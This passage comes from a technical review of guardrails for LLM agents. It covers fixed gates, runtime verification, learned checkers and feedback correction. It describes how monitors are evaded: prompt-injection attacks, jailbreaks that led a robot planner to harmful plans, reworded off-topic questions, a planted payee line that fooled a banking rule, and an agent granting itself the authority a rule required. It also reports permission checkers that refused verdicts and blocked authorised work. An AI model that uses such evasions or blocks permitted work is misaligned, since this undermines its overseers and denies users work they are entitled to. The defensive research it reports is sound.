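All five gates are deterministic, but the share of their rejections that were correct ranged from 5% to 100% across gates. The passenger-count gate never blocked a correct call, but the agent completed more tasks without it. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the 12-point gain. The removal test supports this only weakly, since removing that gate reduced the gain by just 2 points, and they report no error margins for these changes.

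In one task, a customer gives a false time to make a cancellation seem allowed. The gated agent handled this correctly in all 16 attempts across several models and settings, while ungated agents did so at most once in 16. The gate checked the booking record and ignored the customer's claim, much as the boundary check in the migration example ignored the connection's label.

Gates are redundant when the tools already enforce the policy. In the benchmark's retail tasks, the tools reject forbidden calls. The success rate there was lower with gates (57.8%) than without them (62.5%). The difference may be due to chance, and Reddy and colleagues attribute it largely to a bug that blocked corrected retries. On another benchmark, where bad calls generally return errors, a gate that checked whether each tool call was valid never fired in 200 tasks.

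A correct block also doesn't guarantee that the agent recovers. In one airline task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in an unreplicated experiment, but the agent did worse on three of the tasks in which a gate fired.

Reddy and colleagues used the same set of tasks to write and test the gates, and they did not compare the gates with a more forceful prompt. Their gates "fail open": if a gate crashes, the call goes through. This avoids false blocks in a benchmark, but a boundary check with the same design would let actions through when it could no longer determine the state of the environment.

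### Rules about what happened earlier

As Ray's paired cases showed, a call alone may not reveal whether the user authorised it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested rules about a run's history by replaying recorded runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of attacks built from chains of calls that look harmless individually. No agent ran during the test, so the results show when a rule would have fired but not how an agent would have responded.

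Five generic rules require prior approval for any call that destroys data, switches off a protection, moves money, sends information out or operates a device. These rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on a GPT-4o agent and 71.8% of the 483 STAC attacks. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 legitimate AgentDojo runs. In banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of the attacks and 79.2% of the legitimate runs.

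The false alarms come partly from the recordings. An AgentDojo user gives only one instruction, at the start, so no run contains an approval, and the rule "no transfer without approval" flags every transfer. In τ-bench, an earlier relative of the airline benchmark, the agent is supposed to ask before it changes anything. Kekatos and colleagues found that the user gave permission before the change in 52.5% of those recordings. Generic approval rules should cause fewer false blocks with an agent that asks first.

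A more specific banking rule flags a transfer only if the recipient has not appeared in the account's earlier data. Compared with the generic transfer rule, it reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of legitimate runs, but it also reduced detection of attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 legitimate runs, but the rule also removed 75 false alarms across 700 legitimate runs by many models.

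The narrower rule introduced a new weakness. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged run that made the attacker's account look like a known payee, and the rule then missed 94% of the transfers it had flagged before. They fixed this by accepting a payee only if a lookup the agent had actually made returned the name. After that, the planted line never worked, and detection and false alarms did not change. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still defeat the rule.

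These rules test the type, arguments and order of calls. A boundary check has the same weakness if an attacker can write to the database or log that supplies its state estimate.

### Rules about the surroundings

Wang and colleagues did test rules about the environment, in their third set of experiments. The vehicle ran Apollo, a driving system with conventional motion-planning software, so the results are not evidence about LLM agents. One rule takes effect when the vehicle ahead is less than 10 metres away and sets minimum distances for following, yielding and overtaking. Another enforces the law against driving faster than 30 km/h in fog or rain. With rules of this kind, the vehicle obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios where it would otherwise have broken it. The fog rule works much like the speed cap in the dim corridor of the care-home example.

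*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which applies rules about the surroundings to a robot controlled by a language model. The designer writes general rules in ordinary language, such as not harming people. A separate language model, which never receives the user's messages, reads the robot's current map of places, objects and people. It turns the rules into logical formulas for that setting, such as a ban on driving into the area where somebody is standing. A fixed program then tests the robot's plan against the formulas and replaces the plan if it fails.

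The robot's planner used GPT-4o. Prompts designed to defeat its safety training led it to adopt a harmful plan in 92.3% of attempts, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. All the safe tasks still succeeded, but there were only ten. In a test with 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of the same kind of attack from 100% to 0%. Attackers who could read RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time in simulation.

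Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always enforces the formulas it receives. The remaining failures therefore come from the language model that writes the formulas, which has to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of simulated buildings, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time, rising to 12.8% when the model wrote its formulas without first reasoning step by step. RoboGuard is a hybrid because its fixed check enforces rules that a learned model produces.

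RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one demonstration, a user ordered the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore without restriction. Once the robot's sensors had added a person to the map, RoboGuard produced a rule that kept the robot away from that person. It would not have produced this rule for a person the sensors missed.

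*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, by Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), combines environmental rules with the other kinds. Their main example is an agent that helps military staff plan medical evacuations. Three monitors supervise it:

- **Spatial rules** keep landing sites a set distance from known threats, unless terrain shields the site. They also keep patient records off computer systems from which the records could reach an unauthorised organisation.
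- **Temporal rules** require recent clearance before a launch and a launch within an hour for urgent casualties.
- **Text rules** search free text for patient details and prohibited cargo, using a fixed list of words.

Before each call, the gate applies the call to a copy of the simulated world and runs all three monitors on the result. If a monitor flags the result, the gate discards the copy and the original stays unchanged. The gate can therefore check a call's consequences, as far as the simulation represents them correctly.

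Kekatos and colleagues tested three monitors on nine attacks they had designed. Each monitor alone stopped two attacks, the best pair stopped six, and all three together stopped all nine without refusing any of nine legitimate missions. They built the attacks around their own rules, which partly explains why all three monitors were needed. The text rules would miss a paraphrase that avoided the listed words.

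The gate was then tested on 400 simulated missions with a scripted planner in place of a language model. Violations fell from 77% of missions to zero, and successful deliveries of patient records fell from 100% to 85%. The deliveries failed in missions where no permitted destination was reachable.

A much smaller test ran the small language model Llama 3.2 3B on 12 missions in each condition. When an attacker planted an instruction, the agent reached a prohibited state in six missions without the gate and in none with it. When there was no attack, the agent did so in one mission without the gate and in none with it, but the gate still refused an average of 4.6 calls per mission. Zero failures in 12 missions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 24%.

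Kekatos and colleagues also found ways around their own gate. Three tools could place a patient record on a system without triggering the spatial check, and the agent could grant itself the authority that a temporal rule required. They closed these gaps by applying the spatial check to every tool that can place a record, and by accepting authorisation only from someone other than the agent. A boundary check needs the same coverage, because a gate on the migration tool won't protect the database if the agent can also reach it through a command line.

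The spatial rules do test the environment, with the simulation supplying an exact map, but only to judge a particular landing or data transfer.

### The gap between the check and the action

An approval describes the environment at the time of the check. If the environment leaves its domain at random, at an average rate of λ times per hour, the chance that it has left at least once during the t hours since the check is

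Pr(approval void) = 1 − e^(−λt).

With two exits an hour, an approval is void about 0.06% of the time after one second, 1.7% after 30 seconds, and 28% after ten minutes. The formula assumes that exits occur independently and at a steady rate, so it would be badly wrong for a maintenance window that always closes at 06:00.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured what different checks do when stored data changes after an agent reads a record and before it writes. They studied 16 operations on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting access. Each operation has written conditions. The experimenters made some changes that rendered the action unsafe, such as revoking an approval, and some that were harmless, such as updating an audit field.

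When the change was forced into the gap between a separate check and the write, the agent's writes were unsafe in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check. When changes instead arrived at random times and the check ran immediately before the write, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe, because few changes fell into such a short gap.

A database can remove this gap for some conditions by testing them as part of the write itself. Zheng and colleagues compared three tests of this kind:

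| The write fails if | Harmless changes that block it | Unsafe writes under the listed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the monitored data has changed | 100% | 0% |
| The record has changed | 80% | 0% |
| A listed condition no longer holds | 0% | 0% |

Testing the conditions themselves looks best here, but it protects only against listed hazards. Zheng and colleagues added five unlisted hazards, such as a new job starting to use a file that the agent was about to delete. The test of listed conditions allowed all five unsafe writes. The two cruder tests blocked three, because they react to any change in the record, even one whose importance nobody foresaw. The choice between a narrow and a broad ODD involves a similar trade-off.

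To detect a changed record, the database compares the record's current version number with the one the agent read earlier. When the language model had to repeat the earlier number in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, gave a wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals and caused unsafe writes in 14.7% of its decisions. When the surrounding software stored the number instead, there were no unsafe writes.

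Some conditions depend on data outside the record. To avoid deleting a file in use, Zheng and colleagues added a search for other records that referred to it. The search worked if the reference was already in the database, but failed in all 100 trials in which another program was still adding it. Deletion was safe only when both programs had to lock the file's record first. When permission came from a separate service, 9.1% of writes were unsafe because the permission was revoked after the service answered but before the write.

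The experiments used small open models and a mix of changes that the experimenters chose, so the percentages don't predict failure rates in a real company. The conditions concern individual records rather than an ODD, but an engineer could handle part of a database agent's ODD the same way. For example, an approved change request can be a record that the database checks and locks as part of the write. The same transaction could check the server's identity. The age of the last backup may be stored in another system, where the agent's database can't lock it. A robot can't lock its surroundings, so it has to check them again shortly before it moves.

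## Experiments with learned guardrails

Fixed rules work best on structured fields, such as a recipient's name or the status of a booking. Requests, emails and shell commands can express the same harmful act in many different ways, so developers often have a trained model judge them. The experiments on such guardrails concern user requests, tool calls and the tools themselves. None of these experiments gives a model live readings of the environment and has it decide whether developers tested the agent under those conditions.

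### From input to verdict

Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested a policy engine that checks each tool call in five steps:

1. **Input:** the software collects the tool's name, the command or arguments, the working directory and a few details of the computer.
2. **Rules:** it adds a list of rules, each with a short definition, such as "permanently deletes data" or "reads credential material".
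3. **Score:** a trained model returns, for each rule, the probability that the call matches it.
4. **Threshold:** a rule fires if its score is at least 0.5.
5. **Action:** ordinary code looks up what the user chose for that rule, which is to allow the call, block it or ask.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder of old logs. The model might return 0.96 for the deletion rule and 0.02 for the credentials rule. Only the deletion rule fires, and the engine blocks the command or asks the user.

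Beno mostly used decision models, which return probabilities without writing any text. A language model acting as judge reads the policy and the action in a prompt and writes a verdict, sometimes after reasoning. It may give different verdicts on the same action. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 24 out-of-scope actions through the permission checker of Anthropic's Claude Code three times, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

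Errors can arise before a model scores an action. When Beno cut the 20 longest actions down to their first 16 KiB, the share of hazards that ten of the models detected fell from 100% to 65.2%, because the cut had removed the evidence. The wording of the rules also affected the results. With one-sentence definitions, a decision model called Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of hazards and interrupted 30.6% of 252 harmless actions. With examples and counterexamples added to each rule, it detected 98.2% and interrupted 4.8%. On 16 new scenarios, it detected 95.6% of hazards and interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions.

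Three strong models kept nearly all of the gain when Beno rewrote the examples as prose, so the extra information probably mattered more than its format. Part of the gain comes from closer agreement with the labels, because the longer texts include distinctions that the labellers used but the short definitions left out. The tool calls were synthetic because the users' real ones are private.

### Why most alarms can be false

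Suppose one action in 200 breaks a rule, and a guardrail misses 10% of violations and blocks 2% of compliant actions. Out of 20,000 actions, 100 are violations, and the guardrail blocks 90 of them. It also blocks 398 of the 19,900 compliant actions. Only 90 of the 488 blocked actions, or about 18%, are violations.

With q for the share of violations, m for the miss rate and f for the false-block rate, the general formula is

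Pr(violation | alarm) = q(1 − m) / (q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f).

When violations are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends much more on the false-block rate f than on the miss rate m. In this example, halving m raises that share only to 19%, while halving f raises it to 31%. The best models in Beno's test missed at most 1.3% of hazardous actions. Yet at Jev's interruption rate of 4.8%, with one hazardous action in 200, only about 9% of its alarms would be real. The share would probably be higher in ordinary work, because some of the harmless actions in the test were meant to look dangerous. Still, a user who sees ten false alarms for each real one may well start approving requests without reading them.

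False blocks also add up over a task. As with the repeated boundary check, a false-block rate of 2% per step interrupts about a third of compliant 20-step episodes if the errors are independent (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%). Keeping this to 5% of episodes would require a rate of about 0.26% per step. But independence is a strong assumption. At the 2% rate, false blocks could affect as few as 2% of episodes if they all fell in the same ones, as they might when an agent keeps retrying one harmless command, or as many as 40% if no episode had more than one.

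Adding rules increases false interruptions, much as adding steps does. With short definitions, Jev wrongly fired a given rule only 2.5% of the time, but the engine checked 23 such rules on every action, so it interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions.

### Hybrids in which a model supplies the rules

Some guardrails use a language model to write or select the rules and ordinary code to apply them. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. Its language model receives a policy in plain language, the protected agent's log and a few similar past cases. It writes a plan for the check and turns the plan into Python code, which a program runs. The code can call functions that developers supply, such as one that checks which databases a role may open.

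In one test case, a nurse's question required the medication and diagnosis databases, but nurses had no access to the diagnosis database. When a language model judged the request directly, it added the diagnosis database to the nurse's permitted list and allowed the request. GuardAgent's code used the list as written and blocked the request.

With GPT-4 in both roles, GuardAgent classified 98.7% of 316 medical requests correctly, against 97.5% for the direct judge. The difference was larger on 200 web tasks with rules such as "no car rental without a driving licence", where GuardAgent scored 90.0% and the direct judge 82.5%. GuardAgent still missed 20% of the violations there. It did worst on a broad rule about films, music and video, where the model often failed to connect the task with the rule, and running the code exactly can't make up for a relevant rule that the model left out of it.

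Xiang and colleagues also report poor results for "hardcoded safety rules", but these rules were instructions in the agent's own prompt. The researchers did not test a hand-written program that looks up the user's role in a table, which would have been the natural fixed check for the medical requests.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses models at more stages. GPT-4o extracted rules from policy documents and translated them into logical formulas. When the protected agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that type of action. It then uses models and other tools to decide whether conditions such as user consent are met, and a program checks each formula.

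The final verdict is softer than that check suggests. Each rule r has a learned weight θ_r, and the probability of an outcome is proportional to

exp(sum of θ_r over the rules that the outcome satisfies).

ShieldAgent allows an action if the probability of acting minus the probability of not acting is at least ε, a threshold that the operator sets. Suppose one rule requires the agent to delete a customer's data on request and has weight 1.5, while another forbids deleting records under a legal hold and has weight 1. If a customer requests deletion of a record under a hold, the agent can satisfy only one of the rules. Deleting the record has probability 0.62 and not deleting it has probability 0.38, so with ε = 0 ShieldAgent allows the deletion, even though its own check found a violation. Chen and colleagues chose soft weights because some of the extracted rules may be wrong, and treating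 every rule as absolute could cause many false blocks.

They compared four guardrails on recorded runs of web agents, some of which they had attacked in two different ways. These are averages over the two kinds of attack:

| Guardrail | Accuracy | False blocks | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 81.8% | 16.6% | 77.7 |
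| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 32.5 |

Checking one rule at a time more than doubled the false blocks, as one would expect when each rule adds another chance of error. ShieldAgent did best, but its half-minute delay is long for an agent that takes dozens of steps. It also did less well in live use, where it explained its objections so that the agent could revise. On GitLab, a site for software projects, the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so nearly half still broke a rule.

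### Requests outside the agent's assigned domain

Bensalem and colleagues assumed in their care-home calculation that a purpose-built check would be better than language models at refusing out-of-domain questions. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well the models refuse such questions without a separate guardrail. They wrote instructions for 21 specialised assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, specifying what each should answer and refuse. Each assistant then received questions within its domain and 3,351 unrelated exam questions, which were asked first directly and then in an adversarial rewording that made them look relevant.

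| Model | In-domain questions refused | Direct out-of-domain questions missed | Reworded questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 1.0% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 26.3% | 5.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |

In *OffTopicEval*, Llama-3.3, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 failed on an average of 12.24% of direct questions and 82.96% of reworded ones. The paper's introduction gives the second rate as 70.72%, which is actually the increase in percentage points. These averages don't describe language models in general, since the two best models in the paper's table failed on fewer than 5% of reworded questions. All six models are from 2025 or earlier.

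A reminder after each question to follow the original instructions reduced Llama-3.3's misses on reworded questions from 96% to 15%. The model still accepted 98% of in-domain questions. With the same reminder, Gemma-3 refused 63% of in-domain questions. An operator would therefore have to test such a fix on the model they plan to use.

*ScopeBench* (2026) gives a newer reason to test each model. Its tasks force an agent to choose between reaching its goal and staying within a stated scope. Models with very similar capability scores differed significantly in how well they stayed within it.

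In *OffTopicEval*, a "domain" is a set of topics and permitted services. For the database agent in the earlier example, a request to migrate the test database is on topic whichever server the agent is connected to. A perfect score would show that the agent recognises which requests belong to its job, but not that it recognises the conditions in which it can carry them out safely.

### Learning a functional boundary

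*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a separate guardrail that Uber runs around its customer-facing agents. It checks each request before the agent receives it and each reply before the user sees it, but not the tool calls in between. Its functional boundary divides all possible requests into those the agent should process and those it should reject.

A language model drafts the boundary by reading the agent's code, prompts and tools and listing the kinds of request the agent can handle. The guardrail then runs on live traffic without blocking anything, and developers add legitimate requests that the list missed. A person must approve each new version before it takes effect.

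This boundary reflects what developers built the agent to do and what customers ask of it, but an ODD also requires evidence that the agent works. A popular new kind of request could enter the list before anyone has tested how well the agent handles it. Pal and colleagues test each new version on separate examples, but those tests measure the guardrail's verdicts, not the agent's work.

They considered four ways to apply the boundary:

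| Method | Classification performance | Transfer to other agents | Operational complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the text with stored examples | Low | Low | High |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Stored examples first, language model for unclear cases | High | High | High |
| Language model with the written boundary | High | High | Low |

These ratings don't include error rates, so the size of the differences is unknown. Pal and colleagues chose the language model with a written boundary, mainly because one model can serve many agents and changing the boundary only requires editing the text. Their model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, writes a single word, "allow" or "block". In load tests on one processor, it took a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds.

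They then tested what information the model needs, using 2,000 requests and replies for four kinds of agent. Many of the out-of-domain requests were valid for one of the other agents, which makes them harder to recognise as out-of-domain than trivia questions.

| Information given to the model | Out-of-domain missed | Attacks missed | Legitimate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 42.7% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
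| List of allowed requests | 16.7% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Revised list of allowed requests | 6.5% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| List of forbidden requests | 85.5% | 12.8% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 3.2% | 0.8% | 8.2% |

A list of forbidden requests was nearly useless against requests that were merely out of scope, because nobody can list everything outside an agent's purpose. For the same reason, an ODD that states the permitted conditions is probably better than a list of known hazards.

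The labels in this test came from the same list of allowed requests that the guardrail received, so the comparison with the general description partly measures the benefit of having the labelling criteria. The evidence for the revised list is stronger, because Pal and colleagues revised it using errors from one half of the data and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy there was 96.0%, compared with 92.4% for the original list on the first half. They report false blocks below 1% and misses below 2% in production.

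*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a small learned gate that developers build from in-domain requests alone. They therefore do not need to collect examples of everything an agent should refuse, but the paper warns that false rejections could affect some groups of users or topics more than others.

### When nobody has stated the boundary

Coding agents increasingly use a language model to approve actions on the user's behalf. Yang and colleagues tested these checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In the original runs, the checkers approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions. They blocked authorised actions about as often as out-of-scope ones, so the test gave no clear evidence that they could distinguish between the two.

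Poor judgement was only part of the reason. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark counted other people's files as out of scope, but the request had not mentioned this restriction. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again. One sentence allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a named owner and project.

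| Checker | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stronger models without this sentence did not reliably help. In Codex, a stronger model missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, while the default missed 77. In Claude Code, a stronger model reduced misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because it refused to give verdicts and the product treats a refusal as a block. It also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

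*SudoBench* (2026) shows the same dependence on information. It pairs authorised requests with unauthorised ones that look identical unless the model receives details of the authorisation. Models handled both requests correctly in only 5.8% of pairs without those details. They did much better when given the details, but still refused some authorised requests because the material seemed sensitive.

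A stated scope also helps little if the checker can't identify the target. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number. Across ten model settings tested with the same procedure, checkers that had the scope but no tool outputs missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations. When they also received the earlier tool outputs, which showed who owned each job, they missed 4%.

The scope sentences gave the correct label for all 389 combinations of request and target in the data. A fixed rule given each target's owner, project and environment would therefore have labelled them all correctly, although someone would still have to write software to identify which targets a shell command affects. The learned checkers still made errors even when given the scope. In one Codex run, the checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them, usually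 on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible.

This experiment comes close to testing an operating condition, because some of the scope sentences limited the agent to a particular environment. But the checkers judged whether the user had authorised each tool call, and the benchmark supplied the correct limits. When the agents received the scope sentences and repeated the tasks, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. On benign tasks at least, giving the agent written limits may prevent more out-of-scope actions than improving the checker.

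### Rules and a model with the same facts

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, compared three ways of applying a policy to identical facts. One used logic rules, another a hand-written program with risk scores and thresholds, and the third a language model, gpt-oss-120b, with the policy in its prompt. In the first test, each method decided whether to admit 16 software tools, half of which had hidden malicious behaviour. The evidence increased in four stages:

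| Evidence | Logic rules | Scoring program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's description | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Plus its calls to the operating system | 81% | 81% | 63% |
| Plus its effects in a trial run | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Plus its source code | 81% | 69% | 81% |

These accuracies varied more with the evidence than with the method. No method could do better than chance on descriptions, because the malicious tools had kept the descriptions of the harmless originals. Source code revealed more malicious behaviour, but it also led the methods to reject some harmless tools that could run commands or capture the screen.

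The second test had 20 situations in which an agent used tools. In one, the agent read customer records from a database and then updated a project on an outside website. Each step was acceptable alone, but together they could have sent the records outside the company. All three methods classified all 20 situations correctly. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the explicit rules from the language model's prompt, its score fell to 15, with four false blocks and one miss. When they removed the scoring program's rules about combinations of steps, its score fell to 16, and all four errors were misses.

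The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look because Ravindran and Deochake developed the situations together with the rules. Twenty correct answers are compatible with a true error rate of about 16%. The results cover tools and sequences of tool calls, but not checks of the agent's environment.

In the second test, the language model used an average of 2,748 input tokens and 586 output tokens per decision. The logic rules used none, and running them took negligible time compared with gathering the facts. Most of the effort they required was expert work to write the rules and exceptions. Ravindran and Deochake give no times in milliseconds, but other experiments show the rough range. AgentSpec's fixed predicates took under 3 milliseconds, while Jev took 120 milliseconds and cost $0.46 per thousand requests. For many agents, a fast learned guardrail is now cheap enough to run on every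 call.

### What fixed rules cannot read

The case for learned guardrails is that much of what an agent handles is ordinary language. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, point out that established access-control systems apply formal policies to structured data, while agent guardrails must judge prompts, arguments and replies. No formal policy language yet exists that would let a program always decide whether such text complies. They accept that language-model classifiers add randomness to enforcement and recommend adding risk assessment and human review.

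Some of the harmless actions in Beno's dataset write a note that merely quotes a deletion command. A rule that searches for the command would block the note, and a longer list of commands wouldn't fix that. The ten strongest decision models didn't depend on such lists. When Beno replaced the names of commands, tools and files in the rule examples with general descriptions, the share of hazards these models detected changed by at most half a percentage point.

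Learned guardrails can also be used before anybody has written a complete specification. Jev detected most hazards from one-sentence definitions, and a model can apply the requirements about tone or common sense that Hong and colleagues could not turn into rules. But a model can't recover facts missing from its input, as Ray's test of 23 judges showed. Attackers can also raise a learned guardrail's miss rate by adapting to it.

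## Experiments with feedback-based correction

An agent that has made a mistake, or that a guardrail has stopped, can often still finish its task if it learns what went wrong. Researchers use the word "feedback" for three different sources of that information:

- **The environment's report** arrives after an action. A database error and a camera image of an empty gripper are both examples.
- **The model's critique of its own output** comes from the same model that made the mistake and adds no new facts about the world.
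- **A gate's explanation of a block** gives the agent the reason its proposal did not run.

The gate's explanation is the only feedback that always arrives before the action takes effect. A model can also review a draft before anyone uses it, but if the model approves a bad draft, nothing prevents its use.

### Reports from the environment

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, gave a language model a list of skills that a robot had already learned, such as picking up an object. The model chose a skill and the robot tried it. Other software then reported in the model's prompt whether the attempt had worked and which objects were in view, and the model chose again.

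On a real robot arm with noise deliberately added to its movements, the success rate at stacking blocks and sorting groceries was 20% when the model received only one description of the scene at the start, and 90% when it received both kinds of report after every step. Each task had only ten runs. In 120 trials in an office kitchen, feedback raised the success rate from 30.8% to 60.4%. When people interfered with the robot's drawer tasks, it finished 44% of the time with feedback and never without it.

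In the kitchen experiment, a person supplied the list of visible objects, so the results show what a planner can do with accurate reports. When the reports were inaccurate, the robot repeated steps that had already worked or continued after steps that had failed. The model also sometimes chose skills for objects that were not there, despite the reports. The feedback described the environment only after the robot had acted, and the experiment measured task completion but did not count unsafe actions.

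### A model reviewing its own work

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) tested revision in which a model's only feedback was its own. The model wrote an answer, then criticised and revised it for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, including writing dialogue and speeding up code.

School mathematics was the exception, with gains of at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT's review of its own answers flagged no errors in 94% of them, although only 74.8% were correct, so it must have missed at least three quarters of the wrong answers. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

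*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much an outside signal matters to self-correction. In one condition, the model decided for itself whether to change its answer. In the other, the experimenters used the known solution to stop the process as soon as the answer was right.

| Model and test | First answer correct | After two self-reviews | When experimenters stopped at the right answer |
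|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column can never be lower than the first, because the model has no chance to change a correct answer. The last column also overstates how much the model learned. Each common-sense question has five options, so guessing among the remaining four would fix half of the wrong answers in two further tries. Guessing alone would raise GPT-3.5's score to about 88%.

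They also found that a better first prompt could replace self-review. On a writing task from *Self-Refine*, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt when the prompt stated the requirements clearly, and self-review then lowered the score to 75.1%.

These models are from 2023, so their losses are weak evidence of how much current models would lose. But rereading a plan still gives a model no new information, so even a more capable model can't discover that way that the connection named "test" leads to the production database. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location* (2023) suggests that it works better to have something else locate the error and the model repair it.

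### Retrying after a reset

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) combined an outside signal with self-criticism. An agent attempted household tasks in a text simulation, such as finding a spatula hidden in a drawer. A rule ended the attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The model then wrote a note about what had gone wrong, the simulation reset, and the agent tried again with its last three notes in the prompt.

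The agent solved 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials. Its success rate was about 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent that got the same resets but wrote no notes. The agent without notes stopped improving after six or seven trials.

Because of the resets, this experiment tested rollback (returning a system to an earlier state) as well as feedback. Each reset removed the effects of the failed attempt before the next one began. Outside a simulation, an agent that succeeded on its twelfth attempt would leave behind the effects of eleven failures. Developers still use the method. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a Reflexion agent for smart homes, where a reset cannot undo the effects of leaving the front door unlocked overnight.

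### When correction afterwards is enough

Correcting an action after it has taken effect prevents harm only under three conditions. Somebody or something has to notice the error, it must be possible to undo the effect, and the undo has to finish before the harm occurs:

time to notice + time to undo < time until harm.

Agents often do not meet the first condition. In the airline experiment by Reddy and colleagues, most failures produced no error message that could have prompted a correction.

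Databases help with the second condition through transactions, which group several changes so that the database either makes them all permanent or discards them all. An agent can make its changes, run its checks and discard everything if a check fails, normally before any other program has used the new data. The medical-evacuation gate of Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, which eliminated violations in 400 simulated missions, similarly tried each call on a copy first.

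A transaction covers only what the database controls. Rolling it back can't recall an email or undo the disclosure of a patient's record. A second action can sometimes compensate for the first, but a customer who gets a refund may still have gone a week without the money.

The third condition depends on where the agent is working. Suppose a bad migration makes customer orders fail after one minute, an alarm goes off after ten, and restoring the backup then takes another thirty. The company loses orders for 39 minutes. On a test server, the same mistake and delays may harm nobody.

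Correcting an agent's action after the fact can prevent an incident if the correction comes before any harm. For example, a coding agent might edit a file on its own branch, see the tests fail, and restore the file before anyone uses the code. Engineers call the work of finding and repairing damage incident response. Bensalem and colleagues come close to treating all post-hoc correction as incident response that provides no safety when they argue that feedback reaches a robot's planner too late. They are right about irreversible acts, since a good response to a leaked medical record only limits further damage.

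Whether an action can be reversed depends on the environment as well as the action. Deleting a table is reversible on a test server with a fresh backup, but not on a server that is taking orders. A company that relies on post-hoc correction therefore needs to know which server the agent is on, and a boundary check can establish that. The company can also make some actions reversible for a while, for example by holding outgoing email for ten minutes.

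### Advice instead of a stop

A guardrail that blocks a call can end the run, or it can return its reasons and let the agent continue. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared these two approaches using the same learned guardrail, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads the history and each proposed tool call. The model judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack, and whether the call is safe. In one version, LlamaFirewall, an existing guardrail system, ended the run when the model detected a problem. In the other, the agent received the model's analysis and could revise the call.

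These results are for an agent based on GPT-4o. In the direct attacks, the malicious instruction was attached to the user's request, and in the indirect attacks it was in a tool's output.

| Test | Measure | No guardrail | Guardrail ends the run | Guardrail returns advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
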